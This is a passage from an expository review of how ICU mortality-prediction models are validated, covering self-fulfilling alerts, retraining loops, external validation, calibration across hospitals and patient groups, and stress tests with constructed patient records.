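| Deaths among all 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| PPV | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% | 67% |
| Specificity | 95.6% | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Every accuracy measure gets worse if the alerts prevent deaths and improves if they cause deaths. If they did both, in different patients, positive predictive value (PPV) would stay at 60% and the alerts would seem to have had no effect.

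Hospitals shouldn't attribute every fall in PPV to deaths that the alerts prevented. To lower PPV from 60% to 40% this way, the alerts would have to prevent a third of the deaths among flagged patients, which would be a remarkable effect in an ICU. If they prevented one death in 20, PPV would fall only to 57%. A larger drop probably has another cause, such as faulty data or a different mix of patients.

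Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate both loops with hypothetical cases. In one, a model predicts that a ward patient with sepsis will have low blood pressure within six hours. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Staff may then stop trusting a system that works. In the other, a hospital offers a heart-lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. A model retrained on enough such deaths estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. If the machines improve, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now survive. Something similar could happen without a fixed cutoff if a displayed risk, such as the one shown to hospital doctors in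 a pilot, influenced a conversation about ending treatment.

A prediction can also fulfill itself without changing who dies. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that alter the outcome from those that alter only how it comes about. Suppose a patient would have died on Friday despite full treatment, but dies on Tuesday because staff withdraw treatment in response to a score on Monday. A model that predicts death within 48 hours is then counted as correct when it would otherwise have been wrong. Nobody can observe what would have happened if treatment had continued, so the record looks the same as that of a patient who would have recovered.

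### A proof that good accuracy can accompany harm

The pattern in the table is an instance of a more general result, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove for a deliberately simple setting. Patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether a tumor grows fast. There is one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. The proof makes three assumptions:

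- Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one.
- Afterward, they treat only patients on one side of a risk threshold, so the two groups receive different care.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

A model can be called self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than before.

Under these assumptions, the treatment of exactly one group changes. The AUROC then rises if the two groups' death rates move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Anyone who knows the old and new policies can work out whether the change helped.

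| New policy | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only low-risk patients | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat only low-risk patients | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat only high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Withdrawing life support from flagged patients resembles the first row, and giving them an extra treatment resembles the last. The paper's example of the first row is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A center reserves it for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, which raises the model's AUROC.

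A model can cause this harm however accurate it was beforehand, so excellent results on stored records from several hospitals don't rule it out. In experiments with simulated patients, some models were harmful even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

A second theorem concerns calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated on past records and predicts a 60% risk of death for one group. If it is still calibrated after deployment, 60% of that group still die, so either their treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the death rate. In this setting, an alert that prevents deaths must make the model less well calibrated.

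Real ICUs don't meet these assumptions, because doctors there have always treated some patients and not others, and the mix of patients changes over time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, so the table can't be used to judge a model's safety in a real ICU from its AUROC. But a simple setting is enough to disprove the general claim that a model must be safe if it remains accurate after launch.

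### Retraining on altered records

When a model's accuracy falls, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent patients, but this can undo a successful system. Suppose the unit in the earlier example sends alerts above a 50% risk. The flagged patients have a 60% risk of death, but staff respond to the alerts and 40% die. A model retrained on these records predicts a 40% risk for similar patients and sends no alert, so the death rate returns to 60%. The next round of retraining brings the alerts back. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this kind of instability model oscillation.

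Vaid and colleagues tested such effects in a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after ICU admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the losses in three scenarios:

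| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| A mortality model is used, then retrained once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A kidney model is used, then developers train a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Both models are used at the same time | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

In the second scenario, a kidney-injury alert already in use can distort the data later used to train a mortality model. Kidney injury often comes before death, so an alert that works also prevents some deaths. The new model is then trained on patients who had the warning signs of death but survived because of an alert that its data don't record. When two models are used together, staff who act on one score can make the other out of date within hours. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* says that predictions should therefore use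 freshly gathered data, which can be costly or impractical.

A simulation of this kind has to assume how often staff act on an alert and how often their action prevents the event, so it doesn't show that any hospital has suffered these losses. If staff ignore most alerts, or if their response rarely helps, few outcomes change and retraining does little damage of this kind. The simulated losses are in accuracy, not lives. They arise because the simulation assumes that the alerts work, and a real system might lose accuracy for other reasons.

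### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to predict risk under a stated treatment policy, such as the risk of death if full life support continues, or if doctors don't start the heart-lung machine. Researchers can estimate these risks from randomized trials, but those are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. If researchers use ordinary patient records instead, they have to adjust for the reasons behind each treatment decision. One method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone in their condition, so that the treated and untreated groups are comparable on recorded characteristics.

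Weighting fails if doctors acted on something they didn't record, such as how a patient looked. It also fails if almost everyone in a group received the same care. If nearly all pneumonia patients with asthma go to the ICU, no weighting can show how they would do at home. Risk under full life support is especially hard to estimate, because doctors withdraw treatment from patients they think will die, and they may base that judgment on information that isn't in the record.

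Vaid and colleagues recommend recording which patients the alerts affected, and ACP Internist notes that most other suggested fixes depend on this. A log can show that a doctor opened an alert and ordered a drug ten minutes later, but not whether the doctor would have ordered it anyway. Developers also have to decide what to do with the affected patients' data. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving these patients' outcomes less weight in training, which leaves less data to learn from. For a mortality alert, this mainly reduces the data from high-risk patients, which are the most important for training the model.

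A hospital could also hold back alerts from a random share of patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this so that developers can retrain a model on outcomes its scores didn't influence. The paper shows how to choose the size of the group, which must be large enough to train an accurate model but small enough to limit how many patients go without a score that could have helped them. Its example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, rather than an ICU model.

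The held-out group would also show whether the alerts help. If 60% of would-be flagged patients died without an alert and 40% died with one, the hospital would know that the alerts had lowered its PPV by preventing deaths. But if the alerts do save 20 of every 100 flagged patients, withholding them from ten such patients would lead to two more deaths on average. An ICU that admits 1,000 patients a year and withholds alerts for 10% of them would record only about eight deaths a year in that group, at the 8.1% death rate that Ranzani and colleagues found, so many hospitals would have to pool their data to retrain a model this way. Staff who care for both groups may also apply what they learn from the alerts to patients without them, which would make the groups more alike.

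Patients in a holdout group still receive ventilation and drugs, and clinicians still make decisions about their life support. A model trained on these patients therefore still estimates risk under current care, and asthma could still look protective. Van Geloven and colleagues mention the option of using such models only for purposes other than treatment decisions, such as psychological support and care planning. That restriction would be hard to maintain in an ICU, because planning care for a patient who may die often includes deciding whether to limit life support.

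## Tests on patient records from other hospitals

A mortality model reflects the patients, treatment and record-keeping of the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation means testing the model on patients from other hospitals. Researchers usually run it on stored records of past stays and compare its scores with the patients' outcomes, without sending any alerts.

Most ICU models have never been tested on patient records from another hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in the ICU, in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model at another hospital, as did 12.5% of those that predicted death. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. The evidence is also narrow, since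 70 of the 84 studies used the MIMIC or eICU databases and 36 used no other data.

The review compared only AUROCs because other measures were less common. A scoping review of 43 ICU mortality models by Keuning and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers assessed how well the model ranked patients by risk for 98% of the models, but drew a calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk, for only 28%.

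### Why ranking can survive a move when calibration fails

If better care at a new hospital halved every patient's odds of dying, the model would overestimate everyone's risk but still rank the patients in the same order, so its AUROC would barely change. Real differences between hospitals are less uniform, and some also make the ranking worse.

Hospitals differ in case mix, the kinds of patients they admit. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) combined four databases from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Among patients who qualified for a prediction 24 hours into their stay, the share who died in the ICU ranged from 5.5% in the eICU database to 15.8% in the Amsterdam database. Surgical patients made up 19% of stays in eICU and 72% in Amsterdam. Hospitals also differ in treatment, including how often their units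 limit life support.

Staff at different hospitals also measure different things. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) found a Glasgow Coma Scale score, which measures level of consciousness, in 99% of the Boston stays they used but only 65% of the eICU stays. For lactate, the shares were 68% and 36%. Values can also be coded differently under the same label. Some eICU hospitals reported C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in milligrams per deciliter and others in milligrams per liter, but the records gave the same unit for both. Without a correction, some of the values given to a model would be ten times too high.

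A stable AUROC doesn't prove that a model suits its new hospital. In the four-database study, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on Boston patients, so it seemed to work just as well in Boston. But a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 on the Boston patients, who were evidently easier to rank. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever the new hospital has enough data.

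### How researchers measure miscalibration

Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the observed death rate. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) reports that the score overestimated deaths among 5,033 ICU patients in Mexico. It predicted that 31.0% would die, but 24.1% did.

An average can be right even when the estimates for high-risk and low-risk patients are wrong. To find such errors, researchers fit an equation to the new hospital's patients:

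logit(p) = a + b·logit(predicted p)

Here p is the actual risk, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If b, the calibration slope, is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has fitted chance patterns in its training data. To express calibration-in-the-large on the same scale, researchers fix b at 1 and estimate only a. A negative a then means the model overestimates risk on average, and a positive a means it underestimates it.

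The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. If 11.9% of patients die, giving every patient a risk of 11.9% yields a Brier score of 0.105, so a useful model has to score lower than that. The score depends on ranking, calibration and the death rate, so it is a poor way to compare hospitals with different death rates.

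A predicted risk of 5% has a logit of −2.94. If a = 0 and b = 0.72, the logit of the actual risk is 0.72 × −2.94 = −2.12, so the actual risk is about 11%. For a predicted risk of 80%, the logit falls from 1.39 to 1.00, so the actual risk is about 73%. The table includes other predictions and shows the results for a = −0.5.

| Predicted risk | Actual risk if a = 0, b = 0.72 | Actual risk if a = −0.5, b = 0.72 |
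|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 11% | 7% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 20% | 27% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 73% | 62% |

Suppose a unit wants an alert whenever a patient's risk reaches 10%, because it accepts nine false alerts for each true one. If a = 0 and b = 0.72, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 17%. With the threshold set at 10%, the unit would therefore get no alert for patients whose actual risk is between 10% and 17%, as if it accepted only about five false alerts per true one. It would have to set the threshold at 4.5% to get the alerts it wanted. A threshold of 80% would instead trigger alerts at too low an actual risk, 73%.

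### Mortality models at new hospitals

*Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* (2024) describes how Lim, Gim and colleagues trained a model called iMORS at Seoul National University Hospital and tested it on three outside databases. The model estimates the risk of death within 24 hours from age, nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results and the time since various events, such as the last measurement.

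| | Seoul | MIMIC | eICU | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of iMORS | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.886 | 0.870 |
| AUROC of NEWS | 0.866 | 0.746 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
| Calibration error of iMORS | 0.146 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 0.254 |

The ranking got worse but remained better than that of NEWS, the ward warning score. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk across bands of patients, rose everywhere. Lim and colleagues write that iMORS tended to underestimate risk, which is hard to reconcile with these calibration errors. Only 1% to 2% of the scores preceded a death, so underestimation alone can't produce an average gap of 15 percentage points or more unless the calculation gave small high-risk bands as much weight as large low-risk ones.

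The number of alerts rose more sharply than the AUROC fell. At a sensitivity of 89%, iMORS would have produced 2.3 alerts per bed per day in Seoul. The rate more than doubled in MIMIC, roughly tripled in Amsterdam and roughly quadrupled in eICU. Lim and colleagues consider this acceptable because it stayed below ten per bed per day and below the rate for NEWS. In a 20-bed unit, though, the eICU rate would mean nearly 190 alerts a day.

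The test was also easier than live use would be. For patients who died, Lim and colleagues scored only the last 24 hours. A live system would score them earlier too, including two or three days before death, when they are very ill but an alert would still count as false. The study also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, who account for many ICU deaths.

Uddin and colleagues examined calibration more closely. Their event-graph model represents each reading as a timed link between a patient's stay and the variable measured. It estimates the patient's risk of dying before leaving the hospital once, 48 hours after ICU admission. They trained it on Boston stays from 2008 to 2016 and tested it on 54,696 stays at 205 eICU hospitals. The AUROC was 0.878 on other Boston patients from the same years and 0.809 on the eICU stays.

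The model's raw scores were much too high because the training method used roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors. Their Brier score in eICU was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving everyone the average risk. Recalibrating the scores on Boston patients lowered the eICU Brier score to 0.088. Calibration-in-the-large in eICU was then −0.08, so the average risk was nearly right, but the calibration slope was 0.72, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 in Boston. Because the average was nearly right and most predicted risks were well below 50%, the right-hand column of the earlier table is probably closer to what happened in eICU than the column with a = 0. Low risks were slightly too low, and high risks were considerably too high.

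The model still ranked patients better than the APACHE IVa severity score. On the 48,184 stays with an APACHE IVa prediction, the average of five trained versions reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.788 for APACHE IVa. The model had the advantage of using 48 hours of data rather than 24, but it lacked the diagnoses and chronic illnesses that APACHE IVa used. Gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, also reached 0.825, so the graph design gave no advantage in ranking.

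These averages combine hospitals with very different results. Uddin and colleagues could estimate an AUROC for 115 of the 205 hospitals, and the model did at least as well as APACHE IVa in 74% of those 115. In stays without a recorded Glasgow Coma Scale, it did worse (0.775 against 0.795). Performance in Boston also poorly predicted which methods would work well at other hospitals. Logistic regression came within 0.01 of the event-graph model in Boston, with an AUROC of 0.870, but fell to 0.729 in eICU.

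Better calibration alone would not have made the alerts as accurate in eICU as in Boston. Uddin and colleagues also flagged the 10% of patients with the highest scores, a rule that depends only on how patients are ranked. In Boston, 62% to 67% of the flagged patients died, and they accounted for 44% to 50% of all deaths. In eICU, the figures were 48% and 40%.

In *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)*, Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict in-hospital death at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and tested it on 94,356 ICU admissions in eight US health systems. AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. At the 30% risk threshold chosen at Rush, net benefit was equivalent to 25 correctly identified deaths per 1,000 admissions at the University of Chicago, but only 6 at Emory and at Oregon Health & Science University, where the model overestimated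 risk. Oregon still had the best Brier score of the eight, 0.059, perhaps because fewer patients died there.

### A low calibration error with a poor slope

A model can appear well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by another. The preprint *Staffable ICU early-warning with calibrated multi-centre validation and alert-budget guardrails* describes an ICU mortality model developed on one public database and tested on another. Each hospital sets the model's alert threshold according to how many alerts its staff can review. The abstract reports "tight calibration", but the study's code repository, Sjtu-Fuxilab's *Sentinel-ICU*, lists calibration slopes of only 0.234 to 0.347 in eICU and recommends local recalibration before use.

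The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.023 at six hours after admission and 0.046 at twelve, which gives the abstract some support. An average gap can be small because most patients have a low risk, while the slope is sensitive to predictions close to zero. The model's calibration method can assign a risk of exactly zero to the lowest group. A few deaths in that group would hardly change the average gap but could lower the slope considerably. Either way, the percentages aren't safe to use at a new hospital without a local check.

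Twelve hours after admission, at the chosen threshold of 8.6%, the model produced 30.1 alerts per 100 admissions, of which 32% were correct (about 10 true alerts and 20 false ones). The workload looks light partly because the count includes only one score per patient, rather than one every hour. The median time from a true alert to the event was 139 hours (nearly six days), which gives staff little idea of when to act. The repository labels this a "silent-trial" lead time, but it comes from stored records, whereas in a silent trial a hospital runs the model on live patients without showing staff the scores.

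### Change over time within one hospital

A hospital can also change over time as treatments improve, laboratories replace their equipment, or an epidemic affects who needs intensive care. To check how well a model works after such changes, researchers train it on earlier patients and test it on later ones.

The event-graph model still performed well on later patients from Boston. Its AUROC was 0.900 for patients from 2017 to 2019 and 0.896 for those from 2020 to 2022, although the death rate in the later group was 15.1%, compared with 13.1% in training. Its calibration also changed little, even though Uddin and colleagues had recalibrated it only on patients from before 2017. The model's performance fell far more at other hospitals than over several years at the same one.

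*Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* tested several other models on 4,878 ICU patients from a separate period, and all of them did worse than in the original test. The random forest, another method based on decision trees, had the most stable AUROC, at 0.78, but was poorly calibrated.

Hospitals can monitor a model for drift, but the monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *KAISEN* simulated a drift monitor that tracked gaps in error rates between patient groups. Whether the monitor gave false alarms or missed real changes depended mostly on which simulated set of patients it was used on. *KAISEN* concludes that a threshold tuned on one set of patients doesn't transfer to another. A hospital would therefore have to tune the monitor on its own records, just as it has to recalibrate the model.

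### Calibration in groups of patients

A model can be well calibrated for a hospital's patients overall but poorly calibrated for some groups of them. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, a preprint by Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), compared actual deaths in eICU with the deaths APACHE IVa predicted.

| Group | Actual deaths | Predicted deaths | Ratio |
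|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 1,219 | 1,813 | 0.67 |
| Hispanic | 442 | 608 | 0.73 |
| White | 8,732 | 11,456 | 0.76 |
| Asian | 169 | 220 | 0.77 |

The score predicted too many deaths in every group, but the error was largest for African American patients. If the ratios of actual to predicted deaths applied equally at every level of risk, a predicted 30% risk of death would correspond to an actual risk of about 20% for an African American patient and 23% for a white patient. The same threshold would then trigger alerts for African American patients at a lower actual risk, causing more false alerts for them. In MIMIC, where the study tested a different score, the ratios ranged more widely, from 0.64 for Hispanic patients to 0.95 for Asian patients.

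Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained simple mortality models at one hospital and tested them at another, using the ten eICU hospitals with the most stays. The median AUROC was 0.801 and the median calibration slope was 0.853. They also compared the share of deaths that the models missed among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with the share missed among all other patients. The median gap was 9 percentage points. Which group had the larger share of missed deaths depended on the pair of hospitals, and a model's overall AUROC and calibration slope didn't predict the size of the gap.

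Recalibrating a model separately for each group may not equalize its error rates. In *KAISEN*'s simulations, separate recalibration improved the predicted probabilities but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs, while separate alert thresholds narrowed it in all 48. When groups have different death rates, a model generally can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates, so a hospital has to decide which matters more. The hospital also needs records of enough deaths in each group to detect a problem, because a real gap may not be statistically significant in a small group.

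### Recalibration, retraining and multi-hospital training

Local recalibration estimates a and b from the new hospital's patients and uses them to correct every score. It needs only the model's predictions and the outcomes for a sample of those patients. Cox, Wiersema and colleagues tested 11 older ICU mortality models in *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness*, and most had poor calibration. They recalibrated the models on 1,075 patients from one study and tested them on 2,901 from another. Calibration in the second group was at least moderate, so the correction also helped with patients whose data had not been used to estimate it.

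Recalibration with a positive slope leaves the patients in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. If staff see alerts but not percentages, a hospital can get the same alerts as recalibration would give by moving the threshold, as in the earlier example, from 10% to 4.5%.

Retraining a model on a new hospital's records can improve how well it ranks patients by risk. In *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (2023), de Hond, Kant and colleagues studied Pacmed Critical, a certified product that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave the ICU. It estimates the patient's risk of ICU readmission or death within seven days of discharge. Its AUROC was 0.78 in Amsterdam, where its developers had trained it, but 0.72 at another Dutch university hospital, in Leiden, although patients there were similar in age, sex and weight. Retraining on Leiden data from 2011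 to 2015 raised the AUROC to 0.79 for Leiden patients from 2018 and 2019. Adding two more years of data did not raise it further.

The retrained models still predicted risks that were too extreme, so they needed recalibration as well. Retraining also took more work because the hospitals used record systems from different vendors. The team had to match the inputs one by one and drop those with unreliable data. Leiden also added inputs on illness severity and ICU specialty, which may explain part of the improvement.

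A third option is to train the model on data from several hospitals before using it at a new one. *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues, 2023) found that clinical models trained on several groups of patients could do better in new settings than models trained on the same amount of data from one group. The largest comparison for the ICU is *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the four-database study. Its models predicted death, acute kidney injury or sepsis, and their AUROC fell by as much as 0.2 at new hospitals. Models trained on several databases did about as well as the best model trained on a single database.

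That is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which single database would suit it best. But a good result still depended on having a compatible hospital in the training data. Five training methods designed to find patterns common to all hospitals gave no consistent improvement. The preprint also reports that the pooled models often overestimated risk, so they needed local recalibration too.

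Singh and colleagues got better calibration by pooling data from hospitals within each US region. When they tested these regional models in other regions, the median calibration slope was 0.968, compared with 0.853 for single-hospital models. The regional models were also trained on about three times as many patients, which probably explains some of the gain. The median gap between racial groups in the share of deaths missed fell from 9 to 4 percentage points.

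| | What it needs | What it can repair | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recalibration | Predictions and outcomes for a sample of local patients | Average risk and slope | Poor ranking, errors in subgroups |
| Local retraining | Several years of local records with matched inputs | Ranking | Poor calibration until a further correction |
| Multi-hospital training | Comparable records from many hospitals | Part of the loss of ranking at new hospitals | Poor local calibration, unusual hospitals |

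Recalibration is the sensible first step for a hospital adopting an outside model, because it takes little effort and nearly every model here needed it. Retraining is worth the effort if the model still ranks patients by risk poorly compared with a locally trained one. Both methods rely on recorded outcomes, so live alerts can distort either one by affecting which patients die.

### What stored records cannot show

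Stored records contain information that a live model wouldn't have had. An earlier version of the event-graph model used the length of each patient's ICU stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. When Uddin and colleagues removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834, although another change they made at the same time may account for part of the drop. They also excluded diagnosis codes, because hospitals typically assign these at discharge and the Boston records don't show when they were assigned.

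Even data with a recorded date can arrive too late to use in a prediction. *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures* examined patients with gastrointestinal cancer, most of whom were probably not critically ill. A model's AUROC for death in hospital was 0.724, but it fell to 0.611 when the researchers allowed only laboratory results from before the day of the procedure. Even an exact time stamp may record when a nurse drew the blood rather than when the result reached the record. A test on stored data could then give the model a lactate value an hour before any doctor could have seen it.

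Researchers also choose which patients to include, while a live system has to assess everyone in the unit. Uddin and colleagues started with 65,366 first ICU stays in Boston and kept the 31,142 that lasted at least 48 hours. Almost 2,000 of the excluded patients had died in the ICU before the model would have made its first prediction. For the eICU test, they also converted units of measurement, removed impossible readings and merged duplicate records. A hospital would need software to do this cleaning automatically within minutes, and the published AUROC doesn't reflect the errors that software would make.

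## Tests with constructed patients and altered data

A test set taken from stored records contains only a few patients with each dangerous condition. One common benchmark for predicting death in hospital uses 21,139 ICU stays from the Boston MIMIC-III database, and 13.2% of those patients died. A test set with 15% of these stays would include about 420 deaths. If four of the patients who died had severe hypothermia, a model that missed all four would lose only about one percentage point of sensitivity, and its AUROC would barely change. Repeating the test on other parts of the same database can't show how the model handles conditions missing from that database.

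Researchers can test a warning model by altering real patient records. They can edit a record so that the patient appears sicker and check whether the predicted risk rises, or remove some of the measurements and check whether the model still works.

### Healthy records with dangerous vital signs

In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) built 177,507 cases to test models that predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in the ICU. They started with five survivors whose vital signs were in healthy ranges. For a single-sign case, they replaced one sign with 48 hourly values scattered around a chosen level and left the rest of the record unchanged. Repeating this at every level between the lowest and highest in the data gave 7,075 cases. Another 42,500 cases changed two signs, and 126,950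 changed several at once, including blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature. A further 970 changed the patient's score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness.

The last 12 cases came from gradient ascent, which started from three other healthy survivors. A program calculates which small change to the record would most increase a trained model's error, makes that change, and repeats. Because the original patient survived, a larger error means a higher predicted risk, so the patient's condition gradually gets worse.

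Most of the tests compared three models. Logistic regression used summaries of each variable, such as its average and maximum. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) read the record hour by hour and carried information forward. A channel-wise LSTM did the same but processed each variable separately before combining them. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted death. For the LSTMs, an estimated risk of about 22% or higher counted as a prediction of death.

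| Constructed cases | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several signs in dangerous ranges | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pias and colleagues report that the models missed 66% of the constructed conditions. No model was consistently the best. The channel-wise LSTM did worst when one sign changed and best when several did. It gave patients with very fast breathing an average risk of death of only 5%, and those with a temperature below 34 °C a risk of 1% to 8%.

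Logistic regression gives each vital sign a single weight, so the predicted risk can rise toward one end of the sign's range but not both. If the model predicts a higher risk for fast breathing, it can't also do so for slow breathing. When all six signs were dangerously high, logistic regression predicted a lower risk than for the original healthy patient in every case. The LSTM made the same mistake in about a third of these cases.

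The coma scale adds up scores for eye, verbal and movement responses, and a lower total means a worse injury. Logistic regression did best on this scale, giving every patient with a severe injury a risk of death of at least 30%. The channel-wise LSTM gave a risk of 58% to a patient with a total of 12, but only 1% to a patient with a total of 10 who differed only in having a lower movement score.

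A transformer, a newer kind of network that compares all the hours with one another at once, responded more strongly than the LSTM. Its predicted risk rose with very fast breathing, low temperature, and high systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure readings), and rose weakly with low systolic pressure. It still missed very slow breathing and high temperature. Pias and colleagues also retrained the LSTM with extra artificial deaths or with more weight on real ones. Neither method helped much, because both rely on the deaths already in the training data.

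### Problems with the expected answers

These percentages depend on which patients the researchers expected to die. Two doctors, apparently both co-authors, reviewed 18 cases. For the other 177,489, the researchers used the rule that a patient whose vital signs stay in a dangerous range will die. They based the ranges on medical literature about what is normal in healthy people.

Many real patients with such readings survive. *Meeting medical emergency response criteria for hypertension* (Tsang, Bacchi and colleagues, 2024) covered 15,734 admissions to general wards in Adelaide, Australia, where 5.6% of patients died. Its results imply that about 37% of patients died if their breathing rate fell to seven a minute or lower at any point. About 7% died if their systolic pressure reached 200, which was not significantly more than average. An alert threshold of 22% should therefore flag the first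 group but not the second. The constructed patients had abnormal readings for two days, which is probably more dangerous than a single abnormal reading, but that doesn't justify expecting all of them to die.

ICU data support the rule for some signs and not for others. *Mortality rates among adult critical care patients with unusual or extreme values* (2024), which covers 166,959 US admissions, reports death rates of 50% or more at extreme temperatures and at very low glucose levels or heart rates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal patterns of respiratory rate exposure and mortality in critically ill patients*, found that fast breathing in the first 24 hours predicted later death. Patients who averaged 24 breaths a minute had about twice the hazard of death of those who averaged 16. More time spent breathing slowly predicted a higher death rate only when the analysis covered the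 whole stay rather than the first 24 hours, probably because breathing slows shortly before death. A model that gives no weight to slow breathing on the first day may therefore be reflecting its data accurately.

Vital signs also tend to change together. A patient whose systolic pressure stays at 70 for two days would usually have a fast heart rate, a rising lactate and little urine, but a constructed case with only one abnormal sign has none of these. A model might reasonably give less weight to one strange reading, which could be a sensor fault. In the Bern ICU data that Xu and colleagues used, 6.7% of breathing rates were exactly zero. Isolated abnormalities do occur, though. *Errors, Omissions, and Outliers in Hourly Vital Signs Measurements in Intensive Care* reports that outliers in one vital sign coincided with outliers in another only 6% to 19% of the time. Some of the coma-scale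 cases are harder to defend. The patient with a total of 10 opens his eyes unprompted and speaks coherently but doesn't move at all, a combination that doctors would rarely see.

Another weakness of the gradient-ascent cases is that the program used the LSTM to find them, moving each record toward that model's threshold. The LSTM gave the cases it caught average risks of 22% to 23%, so it could have missed most of them if the threshold had been slightly higher.

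The models were also research benchmarks, not products. They used 17 clinical variables, while the Philadelphia system processed 550. The cases were not a sample of hospital patients, so the tests don't support the statement in Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed if current models were used. Staff would also notice many of the tested conditions without a model, because the bedside monitor would sound an alarm.

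Some of the findings don't depend on the expected answers. A model should not predict a lower risk when a patient's movement score gets worse and nothing else changes, even if the patient would survive in both cases. Its predicted risk also should not fall in every case when six vital signs become dangerously high. The models had performed well on the original test set, which did not reveal these faults. The tests are a good way to find faults before a system goes live, although the 66% figure is a poor estimate of how many patients a hospital's system would miss.

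Pias and colleagues suggest using fixed rules to catch obvious emergencies before the model scores a patient. ICU monitor alarms already do part of this, but rules for combinations of signs that change over time are much harder to write.

### Checking only the direction of change

One kind of test checks only whether the predicted risk of death moves in the right direction when a patient's details are changed. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested eight large language models this way, using 1,001 admission notes for ICU patients in Boston. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as raising the heart rate from 89 to 120, and asked each model to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. After changes to vital signs, the predicted risk moved in the expected direction 67% of the time on average. This rose to 88% when the notes contained only vital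 signs and demographic details, perhaps because there was no other text to distract from the change.

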